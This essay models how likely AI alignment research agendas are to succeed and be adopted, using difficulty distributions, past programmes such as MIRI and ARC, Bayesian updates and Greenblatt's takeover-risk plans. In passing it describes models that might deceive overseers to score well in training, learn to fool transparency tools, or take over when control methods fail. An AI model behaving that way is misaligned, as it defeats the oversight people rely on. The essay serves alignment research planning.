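Suppose an estimator knows nothing at all about the difficulty. The shape of the probability distribution shouldn't then depend on the unit of effort, so it should look the same in researcher-months as in researcher-years. Only a power law, in which probability density is proportional to a fixed power of the difficulty, has this scale-free property. The estimator does know that people have already spent an amount of effort z without success, so D must be greater than z. Discarding every difficulty below z and rescaling the rest gives a Pareto distribution:

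**P(still unsolved at effort x) = (z/x)^α**

The exponent α determines how fast the chance of failure falls. Doubling the total effort solves the problem half the time if α is 1 and about a tenth of the time if α is 0.15. After z units of effort, the next unit succeeds with probability α/z, so an extra year of research is worth less the more years people have already spent.

*Predicting AGI* (Fallenstein and Mennen, 2013) uses a Pareto distribution for the time until researchers see a clear path to human-level AI. One of its justifications is that if every researcher-year has the same unknown chance of success, averaging over the possible chances can produce a Pareto distribution. Each failed year is evidence that the chance is low, so the estimate keeps falling.

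People sometimes reach the same form through Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that the expected remaining time is proportional to the time already elapsed. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signs of alien technology might last, proves in an appendix that this rule implies a power law. The rule is surprisingly optimistic when applied to research. If the expected remaining effort equals the effort so far, α is 2, and doubling the total effort has a 75% chance of success.

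### The log-uniform approximation

Few people have an intuition for α, so Cotton-Barratt suggests a simpler model. The estimator chooses a lowest plausible difficulty L and a highest plausible difficulty H, and gives equal probability to each doubling in between. This log-uniform distribution is never exactly right, but someone who is unsure even of the order of magnitude should have a smooth, wide distribution, which is roughly flat over any short stretch of a logarithmic scale. He suggests that someone this unsure should give no tenfold range of difficulty more than 30% of the probability.

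On a logarithmic scale the distribution is a flat box of width ln(H/L), where ln is the natural logarithm. By the time total effort reaches x, research has covered ln(x/L) of that width, so

**P(success by effort x) = ln(x/L) ÷ ln(H/L)**

Differentiating with respect to x gives the value of one more unit of effort:

**Increase in success probability = 1 ÷ (x × ln(H/L))**

In an invented example, L is 100 researcher-years and H is 1,000,000, a range of four factors of ten. An effort of 1,000 researcher-years covers one of the four, so it has a 25% chance of success. Doubling the effort to 2,000 adds ln 2 ÷ ln 10,000, or 7.5 percentage points. Adding one researcher-year to the original 1,000 adds about 0.011 points.

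Those figures apply before anyone starts work. If researchers have put in the 1,000 years and failed, only the other 75% of the probability remains, and the next doubling has a 7.5 ÷ 75, or 10%, chance of success. An estimator judging an existing agenda needs this updated probability.

| Total effort (researcher-years) | Chance of success by then, judged at the start | Added by the next doubling | Chance that the next doubling succeeds if the problem is still unsolved |
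|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25% | 7.5 points | 10% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 7.5 points | 15% |
| 100,000 | 75% | 7.5 points | 30% |

The last column shows a weakness of the model. As failures accumulate, the next doubling looks more promising only because the estimator has assumed that the problem cannot be harder than H. A Pareto distribution has no upper limit, so with α set to match the log-uniform model at 1,000 researcher-years, every later doubling has the same chance of about 10%, and there is still a 37% chance of failure at 1,000,000. The two models give nearly the same chances for the next few doublings, which matter most for a funding decision.

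### Why a single best guess misleads

Many people would rather estimate a problem's difficulty as a single number than as a range. Suppose that researchers have spent 1,000 researcher-years on a problem without solving it, that they will have spent 3,000 by the time anyone needs the solution, and that a funder could pay for 300 more. Someone who guesses that the problem will take 3,100 researcher-years in total will conclude that the funder can turn certain failure into certain success, while someone who guesses 10,000 will conclude that the money would be wasted.

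With a log-uniform distribution from 1,000 to 1,000,000, the researchers have a 16% chance without the extra money, and the money adds

ln(3,300 ÷ 3,000) ÷ ln(1,000) = 1.4 percentage points

The gain depends on how uncertain the estimator is. If the estimator were certain that the difficulty lay between 1,000 and 10,000, the same money would add 4.1 points.

finm (2024), in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, worries mostly about the first estimator's mistake. A familiar appeal for AI safety is that the world is not on track to solve alignment but a focused push would do it, which makes the whole value of a solution seem to depend on that push. finm recommends "moderate fatalism" instead: any one group will probably not make the difference, but a small chance of doing so can still justify the effort. Cotton-Barratt replied that the second mistake matters too. People who expect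 to fail even with extra help may overlook the possibility that the problem is easier than they think.

### Why most problems may be similarly tractable

Under logarithmic returns, each doubling of effort adds the same amount to the chance of success. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (Kwa, 2022) uses this assumption to bound how much tractability can vary. Kwa's baseline is a problem with a 10% chance of being solved by one doubling of resources. A problem ten times more tractable would almost certainly be solved by a single doubling, and such opportunities are rare. A problem ten times less tractable would have only a 10% chance of being solved after ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources. Kwa thinks humanity could do much better than that on most solvable problems, and gives the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved, as an example.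 Most problems would therefore lie within a factor of ten of the baseline in either direction.

The log-uniform formula leads to a similar conclusion. In his follow-up essay, Cotton-Barratt writes tractability as

θ × p ÷ ln(H/z)

where p is the probability of eventual success and θ corrects for how plausible success is at the current level of effort. If the upper limit H is ten times past effort, the logarithm is 2.3. If H is a million times past effort, it is 13.8. A hundred-thousandfold disagreement about the hardest case therefore changes tractability only sixfold. Large differences have to come from p or θ, and for an alignment agenda these deserve most of the argument.

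Kwa lists the cases where the range does not apply. A problem may be impossible, or nobody may have a plan for solving it, as with teleportation. Returns to effort may also follow a different curve. For example, clearing a pile of rubbish from a garden takes effort in proportion to the amount of rubbish, so the next doubling of effort can finish the job.

Commenters on the essay disagreed about the chances of a student who has spent 100 hours on a mathematics problem without solving it. One view was that the next 100 hours surely offer more than a 1% chance of success, since the student might find a trick. The other was that a student who can't learn new material has probably tried every available tool. Which view fits an alignment agenda depends on whether its researchers are still finding new ideas to try, and an estimator can ask them.

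### Problems that may be impossible

Both distributions assume that enough effort will succeed. If the problem may have no solution, the estimator multiplies the chance of success by the probability that it has one, and lowers that probability as failures accumulate. Suppose someone is initially 80% confident that a reliable detector for hidden goals is possible. With the invented range of 100 to 1,000,000, Bayes' rule lowers this to 75% after 1,000 unsuccessful researcher-years and to 50% after 100,000. After the first 1,000 researcher-years, the next doubling of effort has a 7.5% chance of success, compared with 10% if a solution were certain to exist.

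An estimator who doesn't know how difficult a problem is can also overestimate the chance of early success. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for events with little track record, gives a 1 in 2 chance of success in the first year and 1 in 22 after 20 failed years. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* argues that the rule typically overstates the chance of unprecedented events, and recommends choosing a lower starting chance based on comparable cases or common sense. Starting at 1 in 100 gives 1 in 120 after 20 failed years. The corresponding choice in the log-uniform model is L, which an estimator should not set low just to look open-minded.

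### Steps in sequence and increasing returns

An agenda may need one breakthrough before researchers can start on the next. They might have to learn to read a model's goals from its internal activity before they can work on changing them. Suppose there are two such steps, each with an independent difficulty between 100 and 1,000,000 researcher-years. The chance of finishing both within 1,000 researcher-years is about 4.6%, compared with 25% for a single step. Doubling the effort from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years adds 4.2 percentage points, while doubling it from 100,000 to 200,000 adds 12. The chance of success no longer grows with the logarithm of effort, so an estimator who uses the simple formula will overrate early work on the agenda.

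Cotton-Barratt warns that nearly all of a problem's difficulty can lie in one part, in which case solving the easier parts brings a full solution only slightly closer.

Returns can even increase for a while if a project has large fixed costs. Commenting on Kwa's essay, Cotton-Barratt gave the example of a COVID vaccine. Raising the budget from $1 million to $2 million could not have paid for producing a vaccine and distributing it to billions of people, but raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion could have made a real difference. Similarly, suppose an alignment method needs 1,000 researcher-years of predictable engineering, plus a discovery that takes an unknown number of researcher-years, again between 100 and 1,000,000. Doubling the total effort from 500 to 1,000 researcher-years leaves the chance of success at zero, and doubling it again to 2,000 raises the chance to 25%. Early work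 may still be worth funding if it persuades others to pay for the rest.

Other agendas consist of many separate problems, and solving any one of them is useful on its own. Cotton-Barratt shows that such a field tends to have logarithmic returns even in hindsight, if the problems' difficulties span several orders of magnitude and harder problems are not systematically more valuable. If there are about as many problems at each order of magnitude, researchers need about ten times the effort to solve each successive group, for about the same benefit. This argument fails if one discovery is worth far more than all the others, as may be true of an agenda that depends on a single breakthrough.

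### What the record of past research supports

Mathematical conjectures offer a rare chance to check the model because they have clear start and end dates. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, collected 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, 60 of which had been settled. In the simplest model that fit the data, each open conjecture had a 1% chance of being resolved each year, regardless of its age. Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, found a half-life of 117 years using a similar list, or about a 0.6% chance of resolution per year.

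Kwa cites the constant annual rate as evidence for logarithmic returns. If the number of mathematicians grows exponentially, total effort doubles at regular intervals, so a constant chance per year means a constant chance per doubling. At 2% annual growth, effort doubles every 35 years, and a 1% annual chance compounds to 29% over that time.

But Hisano and Sornette found that the number of conjectures also grew at about 2% a year. The number of mathematicians per conjecture may therefore have stayed the same, in which case the data would indicate a constant chance of success per unit of effort, with no diminishing returns. They also had too few cases to tell an exponential distribution from other distributions, and they suspect that the list omits many conjectures that mathematicians settled quickly. The record is compatible with logarithmic returns but is weak evidence for them.

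*Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (2019) studied repeated attempts by the same people and found that some runs of failure are far longer than constant odds would produce. In its model, the chance of success after n failures is proportional to n^(−γ). The Pareto rule of α/z corresponds to γ = 1. The model instead leads to a Weibull distribution, in which the chance falls more slowly and extremely long runs are rarer. Past failures lower the estimated chance of success in both cases, but the Pareto rule may lower it too much.

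### What AI's results in mathematics change

If 1% of open conjectures were resolved each year, a list of 84 would see fewer than one resolved a year. In 2026, AI helped settle the Jacobian conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis within about four months. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the Riemann proof on 20 November after working with the company's Claude models. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day. A week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof in 2035, according to a comment by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

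These results show that a problem's age is a poor measure of its difficulty. The Jacobian conjecture implies that certain polynomial maps never send two points to the same place. Fortune (2026) describes the refutation, a single map that meets the conjecture's condition but sends three points to the same place. The map fits in a few lines, yet mathematicians had failed for decades to find such an example. Age is also a poor measure of past effort. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) contrasts the Riemann hypothesis, which had resisted many attempts, with ten far more obscure problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

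Difficulty for AI also varies enormously. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade. The computing cost about $2,000 in total, or $200 per result. A solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, took 10,000 AI agents and millions of dollars, according to a *Scientific American* report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). In October, OpenAI published results from about 4,000 attempted problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* counts 372 groups of results, most of which took an average of about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro. Roughly nine in ten problems therefore yielded nothing that OpenAI published.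 Costs varied more than ten-thousandfold, as a log-uniform model would lead one to expect, but it now makes sense to measure difficulty in money or computing power.

For an alignment agenda, the change of unit affects both past and future effort. A thousand researcher-years of human failure are weaker evidence of what AI will find hard, so an estimator should be slower to rule out an easy solution. Future effort may also be much larger. If AI eventually supplied the equivalent of 99,000 more researcher-years, the invented problem that had already received 1,000 would have a 67% chance of being solved. A human team that then added 20 researcher-years would raise that chance by about 0.003 percentage points, a hundredth of what it would add if it worked alone.

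That calculation assumes AI can do every part of the work equally well. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to carry over to "anything you can definitely test". Lean can test a proof, but no comparable checker can confirm that a model has no hidden goals. Suppose an agenda needs 1,000 researcher-years, half on tasks with checkable answers and half on experiments and judgement. If AI makes the checkable half a hundred times faster and the other half twice as fast, the agenda still needs 255 researcher-years, 250 of them for experiments and judgement.

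## Estimating whether a particular research programme will succeed

The log-uniform model uses only a range of difficulties and the effort already spent, so it gives two agendas of the same size the same chance of success, even if one has a working prototype and the other depends on an unproved conjecture. Someone who knows a programme well can instead list what has to go right and estimate the probability of each condition separately. The log-uniform model is still useful for conditions that nobody can judge, such as how long a missing discovery will take.

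### What has to go right

In 2021 a group of researchers mapped the main debates about catastrophic AI risk, showing how each disputed hypothesis affects others. The research agenda they describe most fully is iterated distillation and amplification. In this method, a person answers hard questions by splitting them into easier ones for many copies of an AI assistant, and developers then train a new assistant to imitate the person and copies working together. They repeat the cycle with copies of the new assistant, hoping that each new assistant will be more capable while still trying to do what the person wants.

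The mapmakers set a high bar for success, requiring a clear, vetted procedure that makes a real advanced AI try to do what its overseers intend. They defined advanced AI as AI that can do almost all economically relevant mental work, or quickly learn to.

Researchers have to finish the procedure before such AI arrives. On the map, when they finish depends on investment and luck, and the work may speed up in the last years if people recognise a warning that advanced AI is close.

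The method also has to be competitive. Training must not be prohibitively expensive, the finished system must run about as well as its rivals, and teams of aligned assistants must be able to reach any level of capability.

The last condition is that the training objective is aligned at its optimum, meaning that every model with the best possible score at least tries to do what the overseer intends. If a model could get the best score by deceiving the overseer, more thorough training might only produce a model that is better at deception.

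The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Condition | Probability, given the rows above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Research finishes before advanced AI arrives | 30% | 30% |
| Training is affordable | 70% | 21% |
| The system runs competitively | 80% | 16.8% |
| The method works at any level of capability | 40% | 6.7% |
| The objective is aligned at its optimum | 50% | 3.4% |

The product of these probabilities is only 3.4%, even though no single condition looks hopeless. The conditions also depend on one another. A method that is cheap to train is probably cheap to run as well, so estimating each probability in isolation and multiplying them will probably give too low an answer. Because the table already includes competitiveness, the later estimate for adoption should be the probability that a competitive result is adopted.

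Even if iterated amplification succeeded completely, part of the alignment problem would remain. A model can score well on a good objective during training while pursuing a different goal, and iterated amplification does not seem to address this. The mapmakers were unsure how a solution to one part of alignment would fit with solutions to the rest. In the formula, the unsolved part lowers the agenda's effectiveness but does not change its probability of success.

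### Partial success

The mapmakers did not know how to model research that misses its goal but produces useful insights, or how one agenda's insights might help another. They were particularly unsure how to estimate how long an agenda would take. Transparency research, which studies what happens inside AI models, did not fit the map at all, because several other agendas rely on transparency tools and the map gave each agenda a largely separate path to success. Researchers also disagreed about whether these tools would keep working as models grew more capable, and whether a model could learn to fool them.

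The mapmakers illustrated the estimates they wanted with an imaginary agenda aimed at AI that only pretends to be aligned. With its current resources, the agenda has a 5% chance of producing a viable procedure within five years and a 10% chance within 20. With more resources, the chances rise to 20% and 30%. The remaining probability is split evenly among obstacles in the theory, in project management and outside the project.

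This template gives the probabilities used in the formula, which are the chances of success by a given date with and without the extra work. The extra work adds 15 percentage points if advanced AI arrives in five years and 20 points if it arrives in 20 years. Someone who thinks these two dates are equally likely would use the average, 17.5 points.

The mapmakers invited others to describe their own agendas in the same way. A researcher who studies how to make brain-like AI safe replied but gave no percentages. He would have been satisfied with either a reliable way to set such an AI's motivations or a demonstration that none exists, which might at least discourage people from building it. The demonstration would not be a working safety technique, so an estimator has to list it as a separate outcome.

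Partial success can be handled in the same way, by giving each outcome its own probability and effectiveness. Suppose an agenda has a 10% chance of a full solution that removes 30% of the risk, and a separate 30% chance of a partial one that removes 3%. Before any allowance for adoption, the expected reduction is

10% × 30% + 30% × 3% = 3.9%

The estimate would be 3% if it left out the partial solution. If the chance of a full solution were only 2%, the partial one would account for most of the agenda's value.

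Iterated amplification may already have partly succeeded. When asked which safety research had reduced the risk, an alignment researcher imagined that a sudden increase in computing power had made AI dangerously capable. He thought that published discussion of iterated amplification, and of a related method in which AI systems debate each other, would moderately help developers evaluate their models, even if neither method was complete.

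### The 2013 argument over a "medium" probability

Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was one of the first organisations to study how to make very capable AI safe. He had argued that MIRI had a medium probability of success. In *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* (2013), a reader of the forum LessWrong asked where that estimate came from.

Yudkowsky answered that nobody else seemed to be doing similar work. He argued that people would expect paid researchers to make progress on this problem if it were ordinary mathematics, and that importance does not make a problem harder. A commenter replied that he did not doubt MIRI would make progress, but he doubted it would succeed. He said MIRI was racing against people with the easier task of building AI without making it safe, and that being 80% of the way to a solution would be worthless if everyone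 died first.

The neglect of a research area is a reason to value additional work on it highly, but it is little evidence of whether that work will be enough. Whether 80% of a solution is worthless depends on what the missing part does. Yudkowsky would have counted it as a kind of success if other people had picked up MIRI's work after the institute closed.

Carl Shulman, then a research fellow at MIRI, also thought the estimate was too high. He argued that if 10 to 50 people could solve the problem in less than 50 years, then 100 to 500 AI systems, not much smarter than people but running 1,200 times faster, could solve it in less than a month. The easier the problem is, the more likely it is that someone else will solve it, so optimism about the research weakens the case that MIRI's work will be decisive. Shulman still considered MIRI worth funding, because a project that might prevent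 extinction can be worthwhile with far less than a 10% chance of success. Governments had spent more than $100 million on the asteroid threat, although the yearly chance of an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs is about one in 100 million.

Another participant, Wei Dai, compared Yudkowsky to philosophers who believe they have solved a philosophical problem, nearly all of whom turn out to have a wrong or incomplete answer. Yudkowsky objected that such comparisons would also have ruled out Google and Apple in advance. Shulman replied that base rates can take account of individual differences. Someone forecasting a start-up's prospects can start with the statistics for all start-ups and adjust for the founders' experience, their earlier successes and the opinions of leading investors. An estimator can do the same for an alignment programme, though with far fewer past cases.

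A few years later Nate Soares, who by then ran MIRI, explained that "medium" had originally meant a probability large enough to matter, unlike the chance of winning a lottery. Both 1% and 10% would qualify. He was comfortable giving MIRI a more than 1% chance of ensuring that the first designs for human-level AI would be easy to align. Two people who agreed that the chance was "medium" could therefore differ tenfold in their estimates of the agenda's value.

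### Odds from Wentworth, Kosoy and Christiano

The most optimistic estimate comes from John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher. In *The Plan* (2021), he proposed developing a mathematical account of agents and their goals, then building an AI that learns human values. He gave this a better than even chance of working in time, although his median forecast was that human-level AI would arrive in only 10 to 15 years.

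The estimate relied heavily on a prediction that the field would have a workable set of questions and tools within about five years. Wentworth based that timeline on the current rate of progress and a gut feeling. He also expected partial progress to be worth more than any other use of his time. If dangerous AI were only 18 to 24 months away, he would build the best safeguard he could from whatever he understood by then.

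In *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022), Wentworth remained optimistic and thought that the field was coming together somewhat faster than expected. Theory had moved considerably faster than he had expected, but applying it had gone a little slower, and he had missed a milestone. He had hoped for efficient algorithms by the middle of 2022 that would find natural abstractions, the concepts that very different minds would all find useful, in simulated environments. He and another researcher had both tried to do this in the Game of Life, a simple simulation, and had basically failed, but his attempt at a more limited version in an image-generating network had worked quite well.

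In January 2023, The Bayesian Conspiracy's *The Plan (to align AI), with John Wentworth* (2023) still advertised better-than-even odds of success to podcast listeners. Wentworth's *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) gives no odds, but describes one solid mathematical result about abstraction and a "wide open" search for the next. One reader commented that progress looked slow compared with how close Wentworth had said he was.

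Vanessa Kosoy works on a mathematical theory of agents that builds on the theory of machine learning. In Petillo's *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, she calls such foundations the key in practically any world, but she does not say how likely her programme is to provide them, and an essential agenda can still have a small chance of success. She also expected multiple decades to pass before AI posed an existential risk. Anyone who expects far less time has to give her programme a lower chance, even if they agree with her about the mathematics.

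Paul Christiano, who developed iterated amplification, returned in 2026 to lead the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which is trying to explain step by step why trained AI models behave as they do. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC's researchers want to use such explanations to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, and then train the model until the estimate is acceptably small.

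In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. Including smaller benefits, he expects the next few years of ARC's work to cut the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent, for example from 20% to 19.6% (4,000 microdooms). If all of this 2% relative reduction came from the 10% chance of full success, the other factors, including how much ARC's work raises the chance of success, would have to multiply to 20%. Since the smaller benefits also contribute, Christiano's implied figure must be lower.

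A funder can check his 10% against his views on ARC's two main bets. He thinks it very likely that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, but he gives less than even odds that finding an explanation is not much harder than training the network to show the behaviour. If we use 90% and 40% as illustrative figures, the chance that both bets succeed is 36%. For the overall chance to be 10%, everything else, such as finishing in time and making the method work on models trained on real-world data, must then have about a 28% chance of going right. A funder who thinks 28% is too high should lower the 10%.

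Christiano also gives odds for other people's programmes, including a 20–30% chance that existing methods for alignment and control break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. When a commenter objected that these methods have not aligned even today's models, Christiano explained that by "break down" he meant that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. He added that a takeover could still happen in the other 70–80% of cases, because developers might apply sound methods badly. The 70–80% is therefore the chance that the methods can work in principle, and using it as their probability of success would be an overestimate.

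All these figures come from people who chose to work on the programmes they describe or have good reasons to promote them. A researcher who thought an agenda had a 1% chance when most colleagues thought 10% would probably work on something else. The people who remain to estimate its odds are therefore the optimists, even if they are all honest. Opinions from researchers who considered joining but decided not to would help correct for this, as would the record of earlier programmes.

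### What became of earlier programmes

MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) says that the institute made the theory of agents its main focus in 2013 and added a more engineering-heavy programme in 2017, which became its main focus and remained so until 2020. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported limited progress on the newer programme and quoted Soares as saying that it had "largely failed", in the sense that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort.

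MIRI continued working on the theory of agents at that point. But MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reported that the organisation had become increasingly pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and that its new priority was to persuade the public and governments to halt the most advanced AI development. The theory had not produced a method for building safe AI. An employee, commenting on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, still called that work a "slam dunk" at the time, because many of its ideas have become basic to how AI researchers discuss agents. Someone would therefore score the work as a failure only if they counted finished methods and ignored its influence on other researchers.

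Iterated amplification hasn't led to the vetted procedure that the 2021 map required, and Christiano has moved to a different agenda. He now thinks an essay he wrote in 2016 put too much emphasis on inventing methods and too little on scientific understanding.

In July 2023, OpenAI gave its new Superalignment team four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both of the team's leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a quarter of the way through the four years. The team had published experiments in which weaker models supervised stronger ones.

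None of these four programmes reached its main goal. A report for Open Philanthropy on forecasting human-level AI describes a family of rules, including Laplace's rule, for estimating the chance of success after repeated failures. The user chooses the chance of success on the first trial, a number of imaginary earlier successes that determines how quickly failures lower the estimate, a starting date, and what counts as a trial. If each programme is a trial, the first has a 1 in 10 chance, and there is one imaginary success, then four failures lower the chance for the next programme to 1 in 14, or about 7%. Laplace's rule, which starts from 1 in 2, gives 1 in 6.

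Four cases are too few to settle much, and two of them come from the same institute. The cases are also famous for their ambition. Developers did use alignment research when they trained models on human feedback, but few people would call that method a failed or a successful attempt to align superintelligent AI, because its aims were more modest. A programme with modest aims needs its own reference class and a lower effectiveness in the formula.

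The reasons for failure also matter. Superalignment's end is better evidence about whether a company will keep a team together than about whether the team's problem was solvable. An independent institute with secure funding could reasonably discount that case, but another team inside an AI company should give it full weight.

A new programme can nearly always explain why its predecessors' record does not apply. Wentworth expected to move faster than MIRI because he thought MIRI had asked how to build an AI with certain guarantees when it should have studied agents in general. In 2021, that was a specific and plausible reason to depart from the base rate. Four years later he was still looking for the next result, so an estimator should now give that reason less weight.

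### Updating on a result

When a programme reports a result, the estimator has to ask how likely that result would have been if the programme were going to succeed, and how likely if it were going to fail. Suppose the prior is 10%, and the result had a 60% chance of appearing in a successful programme and a 20% chance in an unsuccessful one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of success becomes

(10% × 60%) ÷ (10% × 60% + 90% × 20%) = 25%

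Only the ratio of the two likelihoods affects the updated probability of success. If a result is three times as likely if the programme will succeed as if it will fail, it raises a 10% chance of success to 25%, whether the likelihoods are 60% and 20% or 6% and 2%.

People who admire a result can easily forget to ask how often unsuccessful programmes produce similar ones. Soares once named five open problems in the theory of agents and said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. His colleague Scott Garrabrant soon developed logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Soares considered this serious progress on at least two of them. But talented mathematicians might well have made such progress even if the research was never going to lead to safe AI. If the chance of such progress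 was 60% for a programme that would succeed and 45% for one that would fail, seeing it would have raised a 10% estimate of success to only 13%.

A lack of expected results is also evidence about whether a programme will succeed. Wentworth expected a workable paradigm within about five years, and after four he described his field as wide open. Suppose a programme that will eventually succeed has a 60% chance of reaching a paradigm within four years, and one that will fail has a 20% chance. Having no paradigm after four years is then twice as likely for a programme that will fail (80% against 40%), which lowers a 50% estimate of success to 33%.

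A programme that can fail quickly offers stronger evidence about whether it will succeed. Christiano thinks that if ARC's approach is wrong, there is a significant probability that ARC will discover this within 6 to 12 months. Suppose that probability is 50%, and that an approach that will work never appears refuted. If a year passes without a refutation, the chance of success rises from 10% to 18%, even if ARC has announced nothing impressive. If ARC does discover that its approach is wrong, a funder can stop paying after one year instead of five.

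Sometimes two pieces of evidence support opposite conclusions. For example, researchers on a hypothetical agenda that tries to give AI models a good character through training might report that a trained model hardly ever misbehaves on a test that looks nothing like the training examples.

A later review of many such attempts, by colleagues at the same company, is less encouraging. They conclude that most changed a model's behaviour only in situations close to the training examples.

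Suppose success means that a model's good character still holds when the model is far more capable than people, and that this had a 20% chance before either finding. A programme that will succeed might have had an 80% chance of producing the good test result along the way. A programme that will fail could easily have produced it too, say with a 50% chance, because nobody can yet run the test on a superhuman AI. Christiano fears that very capable models will learn to do whatever training rewards, however developers set up the details. If so, good behaviour in weaker models would be little evidence of how later ones will behave. With these likelihoods, the good test result raises the probability of success from 20% to 29%.

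The discouraging review might have had a 40% chance of appearing if the programme was going to succeed, since early methods often work poorly, and a 70% chance if it was going to fail. It brings the estimate back down to 19%. Even this small net change may be too precise, because both findings come from the same company and Lindsey may already have taken the earlier experiments into account. If he did, the two likelihood ratios can't just be multiplied, and his assessment should count only for what it adds to the experiments.

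A much larger update would require the good behaviour to persist in the most capable models when they had good evidence that nobody was testing them.

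## Whether developers will use the result

A technique that works reduces risk only if developers use it on the models that could cause a catastrophe. Anyone estimating the probability of adoption first has to define "use". Suppose a company runs a new monitor on its public chatbot but not on the AI agents that write its own training code. If the danger comes from those agents, this doesn't count as adoption in the formula.

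### What adoption costs, and who has to pay

Most safety techniques have drawbacks for the developer. A monitor that reads every action of an AI agent needs extra computing power. A model that stops to ask for permission finishes fewer tasks on its own, and a three-month test can delay a release by three months. Safety researchers call the total of these drawbacks the alignment tax. Some techniques have benefits that outweigh their drawbacks. For example, developers were quick to train models on human feedback because it made their chatbots more useful. If an estimate already makes a low alignment tax a condition of success, as the 2021 map of iterated amplification did, reducing the adoption probability because of the tax would count it twice.

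The adoption probability also depends on how many developers have to use the technique. In an invented example, three companies have an 80%, a 50% and a 10% chance of using it. If only one of them will ever build a dangerous system, and the chances that it will be each company are 50%, 30% and 20%, the adoption probability is

50% × 80% + 30% × 50% + 20% × 10% = 57%

But suppose all three will build such a system, and any one of them would cause the catastrophe without the technique. Then all three have to adopt it. If they decide independently, the chance of that is 80% × 50% × 10%, or 4%. If they influence one another, the chance could be higher, but it can't exceed 10%, because the most reluctant company has only a 10% chance of adopting the technique.

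Preventing misuse often comes closer to requiring every developer to adopt the result, since a terrorist who wants help making a virus needs only one capable model without safeguards. For loss of control, the leading developer's choice may matter more, if the first company with very capable AI can use it to defend against dangerous systems that others build later.

### Greenblatt's Plans A to E

How much developers will give up for safety depends on political and corporate will. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, the AI control researcher Greenblatt (2025) describes five levels of this will, each with its own plan. At higher levels, the leading developers have more lead time, meaning time they can spend on safety before a rival catches up.

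| Plan | Who is willing to act | What safety work gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years, with a slow and controlled increase in AI capabilities |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years of lead time |
| C | The leading AI company | The company's own lead of 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company | A limited amount of computing power |
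| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing, so the priority is to create more will |

Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. The 68-point difference reflects more than adoption, because Plan A also gives researchers about ten years, which raises the chance that techniques will work.

The two figures are not baselines either, because each already includes the safety work that its plan allows. For a promising agenda, the correction could be substantial under Plan A, but it is close to zero under Plan E because hardly anyone would use the result.

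A 2026 roadmap for Plan C assumes that a responsible company leads its competitors by 1 to 12 months and that its leaders will make large sacrifices to prevent a takeover, such as slowing down for several months. But it also assumes that they lean towards pressing ahead and will accept a large risk to improve their chances of winning. The roadmap says a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably still the most likely outcome. It also says real companies are likely to behave much less reasonably than this, so an adoption probability that assumes Plan C must also account for the chance that Plan C never happens.

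The leading developer may be willing to adopt a technique but not have enough time. Suppose its lead under Plan C is equally likely to be any length from two to nine months, and a technique takes four months to apply. The leader can finish before a rival catches up in 71% of cases. If a second technique also takes four months and cannot start until the first is finished, the leader can finish both in only 14% of cases. So even if two agendas each look adoptable, the leader may have time for only one.

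Under Plan D, a small team can't delay a release, but it may be able to use a technique that needs few resources without asking the company's leaders for much. An agenda that needs a large share of the company's computing power would probably not be adopted.

### Why adoption is lowest where it matters most

A developer's willingness to prioritize safety affects the baseline risk as well as adoption. A careless developer is more likely to cause a catastrophe and less likely to use the research that could prevent it. An estimator who averages risk and adoption separately misses this connection.

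| Scenario | Probability | Baseline risk | Adoption probability | Probability × risk | Probability × risk × adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10% | 10% | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Mixed | 40% | 20% | 50% | 8% | 4% |
| Careless | 50% | 50% | 10% | 25% | 2.5% |
| **Average or total** | | **34%** | **34%** | **34%** | **7.4%** |

The average baseline risk and the average adoption probability both happen to be 34%. Multiplying the two averages gives 11.6%, but the correct figure is 7.4%. If a team raises the chance of success by 2 percentage points and the result removes 30% of the risk, this error increases the team's estimated value from 444 microdooms to 694.

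The formula uses the probability of adoption given the threat, meaning adoption in worlds heading for a catastrophe. About three quarters of the catastrophes in the example happen in the careless scenario, where developers seldom use the technique. Weighted by risk, the adoption probability is 7.4 ÷ 34, or 22%. A survey that asked whether companies would use a technique, without mentioning the threat, would more likely produce the 34%.

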